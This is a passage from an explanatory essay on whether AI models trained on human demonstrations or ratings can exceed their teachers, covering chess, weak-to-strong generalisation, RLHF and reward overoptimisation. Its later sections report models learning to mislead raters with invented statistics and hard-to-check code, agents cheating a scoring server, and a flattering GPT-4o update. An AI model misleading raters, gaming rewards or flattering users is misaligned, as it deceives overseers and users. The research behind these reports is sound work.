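Anna and Ben each blunder here more than half the time. At a low temperature, a model trained only on their moves plays the good move every time, because it is the only move they both play.

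Zhang and colleagues prove that the low temperature is necessary in an idealised setting where every player faces the same positions, each training example comes from a player picked at random, and the model fits unlimited data perfectly. At temperature 1, the model's expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. At a low enough temperature, the model beats the best player if always choosing the most probable move would beat that player. This is true if the data come from a single player who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. It is also true if each of several players is perfect in some positions and random in the rest, as long as the test includes positions from more than one player's speciality.

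The proviso is hard to meet because the model has to beat the best player, not just a typical one. Suppose three people each always give the same answer to a given yes-or-no question. One is right on 95% of questions and the other two on 60%. If their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 81.6% of the time. A model that followed the majority would be more accurate than two of the people it learned from but much less accurate than the third.

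In the experiment, each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its easier settings. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. At a temperature of 0.001, the model that had learned from players rated up to 1,300 reached a rating of around 1,500. The model that had learned from players rated up to 1,000 reached about 1,450, which is 450 points above the best of those players. By the usual formula, a player with that lead scores about 93% of the available points against the weaker player.

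Most of the improvement came from a small share of the moves. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the 1,000 model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player often plays sensibly for twenty moves and then blunders, for example by losing a queen. Different players blunder in different positions, so a model that plays the most common move avoids many of these blunders.

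The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity. They think a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, they found that moves varied less as the rating limit rose. This fits their explanation, but it leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique. The two successful models also ended up near 1,500. Perhaps a fairly small model that isn't shown the board can't get much above that rating, whoever it learns from.

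Lowering the temperature removes errors, but Zhang and colleagues say it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. The model's good moves were mostly ones that somebody rated below 1,000 had already played, or would have played in a similar position. It beat those players by being more consistent than any of them.

### What the data must contain

Players on a chess site all attempt the same task, whereas people who write about the world mostly specialise. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, therefore distinguish three ways in which a model can surpass the people it imitates:

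- Skill denoising: people attempt the same questions and make different mistakes, which cancel out.
- Skill selection: people know different subjects, and on each subject the model follows those who know it.
- Skill generalisation: nobody knows the answer, but the model can put it together from facts that different people know.

They tested all three on a large network of facts about invented people and places, so that the facts could not have been in a model's pretraining data. Simulated experts, each right about some facts and wrong about others, generated paragraphs such as "The birthplace of A is B". The researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts.

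In the denoising test, every expert wrote about everything. When each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, the model still got more than 80% right at temperature 0. The right answer to an open question can be the most common one even when most experts are wrong, because their wrong answers can differ. If about 20 experts name the right town and the other 80 spread their guesses over dozens of towns, the right town gets the most votes. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. Denoising therefore requires both errors that differ from person to person and a way of picking the most common answer.

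People often share a misconception about a subject they don't know, and then a vote makes things worse. Skill selection can still work if the people who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. Abreu and colleagues controlled this with a number α. An expert who is right about a proportion s of the facts in some area writes down each fact there with probability

αs + (1 − α)

When α is 1, people write about a topic only as often as they are right about it, and when α is 0, they write about every topic equally. Suppose 10 lawyers always get a point of law right and 90 other people all get it wrong in the same way. If α is 0.8, the lawyers write 10 correct statements for every 18 wrong ones from the others (90 × 0.2), and the model learns the mistake. Raising α to 0.95 leaves everyone's knowledge unchanged but reduces the wrong statements to 4.5 for every 10 correct ones, so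 the model learns the correct answer.

The experiment showed the same tendency. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they kept to their own areas. Its accuracy fell as the experts strayed outside those areas. The simulated experts seem to have made separate errors, though, so the test was probably easier than a real case where everyone outside a field believes the same myth. For the man who asked about ibuprofen, the accuracy of the answer depends a lot on whether people who understand drug interactions write about them more than people who don't.

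Skill generalisation was much harder. Suppose one expert knows that an inventor was born in a certain town, and another knows which river runs through it, but neither knows both. A model that has learned from both experts should be able to name the river in the inventor's birthplace. To teach a larger model the form of the question, Abreu and colleagues gave it 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert did know. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that no expert could have answered. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in various ways raised the model's score to 37%.

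The model got more than 60% right when it could write out the intermediate step, naming the town before the river. Each step was then a fact that some expert knew, and the model already answered nearly all single-fact questions correctly. So it mainly lacked the ability to combine two facts without writing anything down. This kind of transcendence requires data that contain both the separate facts and enough examples of people combining facts of that sort.

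Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery. Everything their model got right followed from things experts had already written down.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the experiments described so far, the model learned all the facts it knew from the people it surpassed. A large language model, by contrast, already knows a great deal before it learns from a labeller. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when such a model learns a task from a less capable labeller.

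The researchers, all at OpenAI, were concerned about a future in which people have to supervise systems much more capable than they are. No such systems were available, so they put a small model in the person's place. The experiment had three parts:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak teacher.
2. Train a large model on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
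3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60, the large model with correct labels 80, and the student 70, then

share recovered = (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5

A student that only copied its teacher would score 0, and one that did as well as it would have with no wrong labels would score 1.

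The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the weakest teachers were roughly at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Students did better than their teachers in almost every combination, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Share recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
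| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers raters prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the ratings |

On the language questions, the researchers changed the training to also reinforce the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did not help in every case, and it made smaller students slightly worse. On the chess puzzles, the researchers had a small model teach a somewhat larger one, which then taught a larger one still, and this improved the strongest students. The same method helped little with language and not at all with predicting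 preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants on ratings.

A fluent Italian speaker could do what the student did. Suppose a beginner marks a thousand Italian sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and gets 300 wrong. The fluent speaker looks through the marks, works out that they are about grammar, and marks the next thousand far better than the beginner would. She already knew Italian and needed the marks only to learn what the task was. Burns and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. They say the teacher only has to elicit what the student already knows.

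The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can outperform its labeller, but weaker evidence that it can outperform everyone it has learned from. Burns and colleagues note that the pretraining text contained human answers to questions like those in the tests, so the large model may have been drawing on the work of people who were much better than its labeller. A system beyond human ability would have no such examples to draw on, and its knowledge might be harder to bring out.

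They checked this on images, where they could rule out earlier examples of the task. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, labelled photographs for models that had learned to represent images without any labels at all. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The better of the two students reached 64.2%, against 74.9% with correct labels:

(64.2 − 56.6) ÷ (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 ÷ 18.3 ≈ 0.42

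So the effect doesn't depend on having seen people do the same task before.

A teacher might also be reliable on easy cases but useless on hard ones, and this could well be true of a person supervising an expert system. Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the average puzzle but did no better than before, or slightly worse, on puzzles rated above 2,000.

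### Why disagreeing with the teacher can be a good sign

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a theory of when the student wins. They measure error as the average squared difference between two sets of answers, and they prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The student improves on the teacher by at least the amount of disagreement that remains after the student has matched the teacher's labels as closely as it can.

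For example, suppose two houses are alike in everything that affects their price, and each is worth £200,000. The teacher, who is swayed by the colour of the front door, values them at £230,000 and £190,000. The student has learned to describe houses in a way that leaves out door colour, so it has to give both the same value. The closest it can get to the teacher's labels is £210,000 for each.

teacher's error = (30² + 10²) ÷ 2 = 500

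disagreement = (20² + 20²) ÷ 2 = 400

student's error = 10² = 100

The student's error is 100, which is the teacher's error of 500 minus the 400 that depended on the doors, which the student had no way to reproduce. The remaining 100 is there because the student learned the teacher's habit of valuing the two houses too highly by 10 on average. If the teacher had valued both houses at 230, the student would have matched the labels perfectly and had the same error as the teacher, 900.

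The theorem assumes that the student can give correct or nearly correct answers. If the two houses really were worth 230 and 190, the teacher would be perfect and the same disagreement of 400 would be entirely the student's error. The theorem also assumes that the student has plenty of examples, and that the average of any two rules it could learn is itself a rule it could learn. This last condition holds if training adjusts only the final layer of a network, but not in general if it adjusts the whole network. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain matched the disagreement quite closely. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to choosing between categories, with an extra error term where the condition about averages fails.

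A related explanation is that the student and teacher know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is right 60% of the time could learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both answer the same 45 correctly, only the teacher gets another 25, only the student gets another 15, and neither gets the remaining 15. Together they know 85 answers, so the student could reach 75 without any new knowledge. If the teacher already knew every answer the student knew, they would know only 70 between them, and the student could not reach 75 this way.

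Using several teachers helps for the same reason a majority vote does. In the 2024 paper *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, a student recovered about 42% of the gap on a text classification task with one weak teacher, about 59% with three, and about 64% with five.

### Where the effect fails

A student can also do worse than its teacher, for instance when the teacher labels unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) had teachers label images unlike those they had learned from, as a stand-in for people who label things they don't understand well. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of image damage.

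More data can help or hurt the student. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with 75 examples matched every one of its teacher's labels and did about as well as the teacher on new cases, while a student with 2,000 examples did better than the teacher. A handful of wrong labels is easy to memorise, but among 2,000 examples it is clear that the mistakes don't fit the pattern. Burns and colleagues saw nearly the opposite. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes too. Extra data helps a student that can't reproduce the mistakes, but one that can will copy its teacher perfectly if given unlimited data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves for a simple setting that training on biased labels does not lead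 to the true answer.

In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much better result. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days refining the most promising earlier methods on small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, and their best method recovered 97%. Taken at face value, this means the student model did almost as well with a much weaker teacher as it would have with correct labels.

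However, the Claude agents could send their attempts to a server that returned a score, which can't be computed without the correct answers. So those answers guided the search for a method, even though the student never trained on them. Anthropic adds that the agents found unexpected ways to cheat on the score, and stresses the need for tests that they can't overfit. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains then vanished in production. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks for a final test. A person who really is the best judge available has no such answers to check against.

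### Which mistakes survive

Burns and colleagues also tested which mistakes a student learns from its labels. They made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. When the errors were random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When the errors were in the labels of the longest questions, the student quickly learned to get long questions wrong. In another test, the teacher was a simpler version of the student. The student could easily predict the teacher's mistakes, and it ended up barely more accurate than the teacher.

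They then made copying as easy as possible by adding the teacher's label to each question. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence method it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05. This is a bad sign for learning from human labels, because human errors may be much easier for a language model to copy than GPT-2's. Language models are not trained to predict GPT-2's errors, but they spend all of pretraining learning to predict what people say.

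A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example with two groups of teachers, each with an average error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can reproduce the teachers' largest mistakes. They also prove, for a simple class of students, that comparing the teachers with one another isn't enough to determine the student's error. Disagreements show how the teachers' errors differ, but not the error they all share. If three valuers each overvalue every house by £10,000, they agree perfectly, so comparing their valuations doesn't reveal the mistake. Finding the shared error requires some correct answers from another source, though Li and Cai show that a fairly small number can be enough.

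All this suggests that a model trained on people's work can avoid their careless slips, one person's odd beliefs, and the guesses of outsiders on subjects where specialists do most of the writing. It will usually inherit mistakes that nearly everyone in its data makes, and it is likely to pick up any bias regular enough to predict, such as a labeller's habit of trusting long answers. A model trained on the medical writing of 1975 would have given stress and acid as the cause of ulcers at any sampling temperature. Tissue samples from a few dozen patients might have exposed this mistake, whereas more doctors' opinions would not have.

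## Can a model trained on human ratings get past its raters' mistakes?

Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, though very few can do one. Training on ratings makes use of this difference, because a rater only has to compare the model's attempts, while a demonstrator has to do the task well. A rater's skill at the task therefore need not limit the model, but her judgement might, because a reward model that learns to predict her choices will also learn any mistake she makes regularly.

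To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 point makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 points makes it 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

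Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the formula to train models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion website. The steps were those that OpenAI later used to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. For each pair of summaries that raters compared, the reward model incurred a loss of

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

and training adjusted it to make the total loss smaller. The loss is 0.31 if it puts the preferred summary ahead by 1 point, and 1.31 if it puts it behind by 1 point.

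When they then trained the summarising model on the reward model's scores, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with:

reward = r(summary) − β log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the original model)

If β is 0.05 and training has made a summary 20 times as probable as before, the summary loses about 0.15 points, because log 20 is about 3. The penalty discourages the model from writing summaries unlike those the reward model has learned to judge.

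Random mistakes by raters do little harm in a large set of labels, because the reward model still learns to score the better summary higher. But if raters consistently prefer a confident tone, the reward model learns to score confident summaries higher, whether or not they are accurate.

### Skills the raters did not have

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. One was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with a single leg. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a backflip, or to demonstrate a backflip by steering the robot's joints. Instead, the researchers watched pairs of clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip they preferred from each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and do another.

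For each pair of clips, a rater could choose either one, call it a tie or decline to compare them. A choice among four options supplies at most two bits, so the raters supplied at most 1,800 bits. The robot found the movements by trying them in the simulator, where bad ones ended in a fall. This is selection amplification much as Ashby described it, since people supplied a test and a machine searched for something that passed it.

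The same experiments included video games with known scores. In the driving game Enduro, a system trained on human choices did better than one trained the same way on the game's own score. An untrained system seldom passes another car by luck, so it could learn little from the score, whereas the raters rewarded any progress towards passing one. In Q*bert, the system trained on human choices never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Q*bert are confusing and hard to evaluate. If so, the system was limited by the raters' ability to judge the clips, not by their skill at playing.

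The Reddit summaries are closer to ordinary use. The human standard was the summaries that people had written of their own posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a model trained to imitate these to the originals 43% of the time. They preferred those of a model about a tenth of its size, which was also trained on ratings, 61% of the time. For a larger model trained on ratings, the figure was about 70%, or about 65% after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for its summaries being longer.

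The human summaries were fairly easy to beat, since people often write the summary at the end of a post in a hurry. Raters also supplied the training data and judged the final results. But they could check each summary against the post, and they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). So this is good evidence that a model trained on ratings can beat its demonstrators. It can't show that the model was better in ways the raters couldn't recognize, because they were the judges.

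### Judging before the result is known

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that training on human ratings usually sets an "impenetrable ceiling" on a system's performance. They say that when raters judge an action without seeing its consequences, which they call human prejudgement, the system cannot discover strategies that the raters underrate. They recommend grounded rewards, which measure the actual consequences, such as a pupil's exam results after a course of lessons.

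Suppose a rater compares two chess moves, one of which gives up a queen and wins the game twelve moves later. If she can't see that far ahead, she will prefer the other move, and she will do the same with similar sacrifices. A reward model trained on her ratings learns to give such sacrifices low scores, and the system stops making them. If she watches the rest of the game instead, she can see who won without understanding why the sacrifice worked.

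The backflip and the summaries are compatible with this argument, because the raters could see most of what mattered. They watched the robot land or fall, and they could read the post being summarized. The two cases refute only the stronger claim that a system cannot exceed what its raters can do, which Silver and Sutton's argument doesn't require. Silver and Sutton also allow people to supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good, which they contrast with an expert's opinion of the recipe. The people who rated the backflips were similarly judging a result they had seen.

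"Impenetrable" still seems too strong. A reward model might learn what raters want from cases they judge well, then apply it to cases they would get wrong. Suppose raters can spot mistakes in short proofs but not in long ones. A reward model that is already good at mathematics might learn from the short proofs that raters want correct ones, and give low scores to flawed long proofs that would have fooled them. This would be weak-to-strong generalisation. It is possible in principle, but Burns and colleagues found little of it when the task was to predict raters' preferences. If the training data also include flawed long proofs that raters approved, those approvals are direct evidence that raters like such proofs.

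### When the less accurate model wins

Raters who miss some errors can make training prefer a worse model. Suppose a developer has a plain version of a model and a polished version, and raters approve every right answer and every wrong answer whose error they miss:

| | Right answers | Errors that raters catch | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 60% | 70% | 60% + 40% × 0.3 = 72% |
| Polished version | 55% | 40% | 55% + 45% × 0.6 = 82% |

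The polished version is wrong more often, but raters approve of it more often, so training on their approval will favour it. In general,

approval = 1 − (share of answers that are wrong × share of errors that raters catch)

A model can therefore raise its approval by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to catch. To reach 82% through accuracy alone, the plain version would have to be right about 74% of the time, since 26% × 0.7 is about 18%. If sounding convincing is easier than improving accuracy by 14 points, training will probably produce a model that sounds convincing.

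Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, which they could do by running it and writing their own tests. The correct answers in both tasks didn't depend on these raters. Several people without a time limit had settled the right answers about the passages, and each program had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

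Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model on two reward models, one based on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other on votes from a public website that compares chatbots. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had usually tried two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

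| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases the model's accuracy barely changed. For the first row, raters caught 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not being lazy. The table includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in missed errors did not come from the model attempting different questions.

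The trained model's wrong answers were better arguments for the wrong option. Before training, a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. In one case the model made up statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The model's programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, although the students had not shown these tests to anyone during training.

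When Wen and colleagues trained their models on the true standard instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people much less. So the models had room to improve, and the imperfect reward seems to have caused the problems. However, the models were small and are now old, and the raters worked under time pressure. With more time or better checking tools, the raters would probably have caught more errors. Accuracy also did not fall in the experiment, unlike in the invented example. The main result is that approval can rise by 14 points while quality hardly changes.

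Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied one way in which an error can be hard to catch. They instructed several models to write either assertively or cautiously, and had paid online workers mark factual errors in the results. The researchers then checked a sample carefully themselves:

| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
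|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the workers found the fewest there. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught less than a tenth of the errors in the assertive answers, compared with more than half in the cautious ones. The researchers expected this result, so they were not neutral judges, but their expectations alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong.

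Workers who scored the answers for overall quality gave higher scores to the more assertive ones, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may sound more assertive, but a reward model trained on such scores can't easily separate quality from assertiveness. The scores were also much more sensitive to a refusal to answer than to a factual error, which takes more effort to spot.

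### Training too hard on a good score

A reward model also makes mistakes that its raters would not. Stiennon and colleagues found that theirs exaggerated people's preference for longer summaries. They had people make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, compared with 63% for the reward model.

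Mistakes like this matter little at first and more as training goes on. In an early test, Stiennon and colleagues trained several models for the same reward but with different penalties for moving away from the original model. Raters liked the summaries more after light training. As training got heavier, the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is overoptimisation, in which training a model too hard on an imperfect score raises the score while true quality falls.

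Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the raters. They trained other reward models on its verdicts, trained a language model against those, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell along a curve of this form:

gold score = d(α − β log d)

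The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The distance d measures how far the language model has moved from where it started. It is the square root of the average, over the model's outputs, of the log ratio in the penalty formula.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gold score is 1 at a distance of 1 and peaks at about 1.8 at a distance of 4.5. It falls to 1.3 at a distance of 8 and returns to zero at about 12, where the language model is no better than before training. For any α and β, the gain disappears at e ≈ 2.7 times the distance of the peak. With a better reward model, the fall starts at a greater distance. If β is 0.3, for example, the score peaks at about 3.1 at a distance of about 10.

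Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods well, using GPT-4's judgements in place of people's. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so these methods must exaggerate something besides length.

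Developers can stop training early, or keep asking raters about the model's latest outputs. Christiano and colleagues found that continued feedback mattered a great deal. When they collected raters' choices only at the start of training, a system playing Pong, a simple tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally endlessly. Later comparisons would have included these rallies, and raters could have marked them down. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) lists two other remedies, combining several reward models and scoring outputs pessimistically. If three reward models give a strange summary scores of 9, 8 and 2, a cautious developer can use the 2.

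All these remedies bring the reward model's score closer to the score the raters would give. They help when the raters would recognise the bad output, as anyone would with an endless rally, but they don't correct errors that the raters miss. In Gao's experiment, a reward model that matched the gold model perfectly would have no faults, because the gold model is right by definition. But in Wen's experiment, a reward model that matched the raters perfectly would still rate many wrong answers as correct.

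### Newer systems, same tastes

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in trials had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The problem therefore occurs in commercial products as well as in small research models.

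In a much more recent experiment, reported in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra, each had six days to turn the same unfinished model from the chip company NVIDIA into a useful assistant. People then asked their own questions and chose between answers from two anonymous models. In 999 votes where one answer won and the two differed in length, the longer answer won 72% of the time. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

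A preference for length isn't always a mistake. One of the models gave answers with a median length of only 61 tokens, which is too short for many questions, and voters may well have been right to prefer something fuller. The votes also partly reflected ability. Across the ten models, the voters' ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with progress on 12 tests of knowledge and skill, but the model with the best score on a hard mathematics competition came only eighth in that ranking.

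In a second stage, each AI system received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Huang and colleagues then compared the new models with NVIDIA's finished assistant, using a rating that adjusts for length and formatting. Eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA's. The model with the 61-token answers improved most. Its median answer grew to 508 tokens, and it went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's assistant to 35 behind, which means its expected share of the votes against that assistant rose from about 23% to 45% when the two answers have the same style.

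The same models hardly improved on the tests. The median gain was 2% of the gap between the unfinished model and NVIDIA's assistant, and the models that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on the tests (the correlation was −0.19). With only ten models, a moderate relationship could easily have been missed. The voters may also have rewarded clarity or completeness, which the tests don't measure. Longer answers can't explain all of the gains with voters, since one model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. Still, we would expect these results if ratings mainly teach a model to give people more of what they can see. One model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests after the second stage, though nobody has shown that the votes caused this.

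### Whose ratings?

People who know a subject well may prefer different answers from people who don't. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) had GPT-3.5 write poems in the style of ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath. They used the first poems it produced, without picking the best. Readers with little experience of poetry tried to tell these from real poems by the same poets. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Other readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

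Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI-generated poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the real poets' work for AI incoherence. If that is right, a model trained on these readers' ratings would learn to avoid difficulty and write less like the poets it was imitating.

Expert readers can disagree strongly with ordinary readers' verdicts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by trained writers and leading AI models, written in the style of 50 award-winning authors. The 159 readers, some expert and some not, didn't know who had written each passage. When the models worked from instructions and examples in the prompt, experts strongly preferred the human writing, while ordinary readers gave mixed verdicts. The experts' odds ratio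 for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and a lower number favours the human writers.

The researchers then trained a version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works. This time the experts preferred the AI's passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and an even stronger preference for how well they matched the author's style. The model improved because it learned from better demonstrators, one excellent writer at a time. The experts' earlier dislike therefore did not come from a fixed limit on what a model could write, or from a simple prejudice against machine prose.

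A developer who mixes both kinds of rater may lose the experts' opinion altogether. Suppose 90 ordinary readers and 10 experts compare a difficult poem with a simple one. The ordinary readers choose the difficult poem 40% of the time and the experts choose it 90% of the time:

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45%

The reward model scores the simple poem higher by log(55 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.2 points. The gap would be the same if all 100 readers had slightly preferred the simple poem, so training can't take account of nearly every expert disagreeing. Whether it should is partly Hume's question about true judges. If the poem is for a birthday card, ordinary readers may be the right judges. A diagnosis, however, has an independent standard, and doctors would be better judges of it than patients.

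### Why agreement cannot show superhuman quality

Close agreement with people's ratings may not show that a system does better than people. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI models rated the figures in computer-science papers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as clarity and whether the caption matches the picture. The best system's overall score was within one point of the human raters' average 93.4% of the time, while two human raters were within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time.

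The system was compared with the raters' average, while the raters were compared with each other, so the percentages don't show that the system judges figures better than people do. Suppose three raters give a figure 6, 8 and 10. No two of them are within a point of each other, but a system that gives it 8 matches their average exactly. It could do this without using the figure at all. Most of the averages in the study were close to 8, and always guessing 8.13 would have come within a point of the average 87.9% of the time. Deng and colleagues warn against reading their result as superhuman checking of captions. Two raters' caption scores were within a point of each other only 52.5% of the time.

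A better comparison would have the system and each rater predict the average of the remaining raters. That would be fair, but it would still measure agreement with people, and a system that is better than people must sometimes disagree with them. Suppose raters are right about 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions:

- A system that copies the raters, mistakes included, agrees with them 100% of the time.
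- A perfect system agrees with them 80% of the time.
- A system that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, agrees with them 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time.

The copy agrees with the raters most often, although it is right less often than either of the other two. When a system is clearly worse than its raters, most disagreements are the system's mistakes, so agreement is useful evidence of its accuracy. Agreement becomes less useful as the system catches up.

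Preferences are a little more informative, since they can show that a model's work is better than a person's by the raters' standard, as they did with the Reddit summaries. But suppose two medical answers look flawless to a rater, and only one contains a dangerous error. Her vote will depend on something other than the error, such as length or tone, and a million votes like hers would only measure that preference more precisely.

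Developers increasingly use AI models as judges because they are cheaper than people. A model judge may be biased, but developers can estimate the bias by comparing some of its verdicts with true answers, and then correct for it. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such correction can reduce the number of true answers needed by more than half.

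The reason is that a judge's verdicts save work only to the extent that they vary with the truth. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, and verdicts cost nothing, the share of true answers still needed is

1 − ρ²

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. The judge correctly rejects all 20 wrong answers but also rejects 20 of the right ones, so its verdicts are also right 80% of the time. Here ρ² is 0.375, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 true answers to measure the model's accuracy to a given precision now needs 625. That helps, but someone still has to find out the truth in those 625 cases, and if the model is better than any available judge, they can't do so by asking another judge.

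## Can people check answers they could not have produced?

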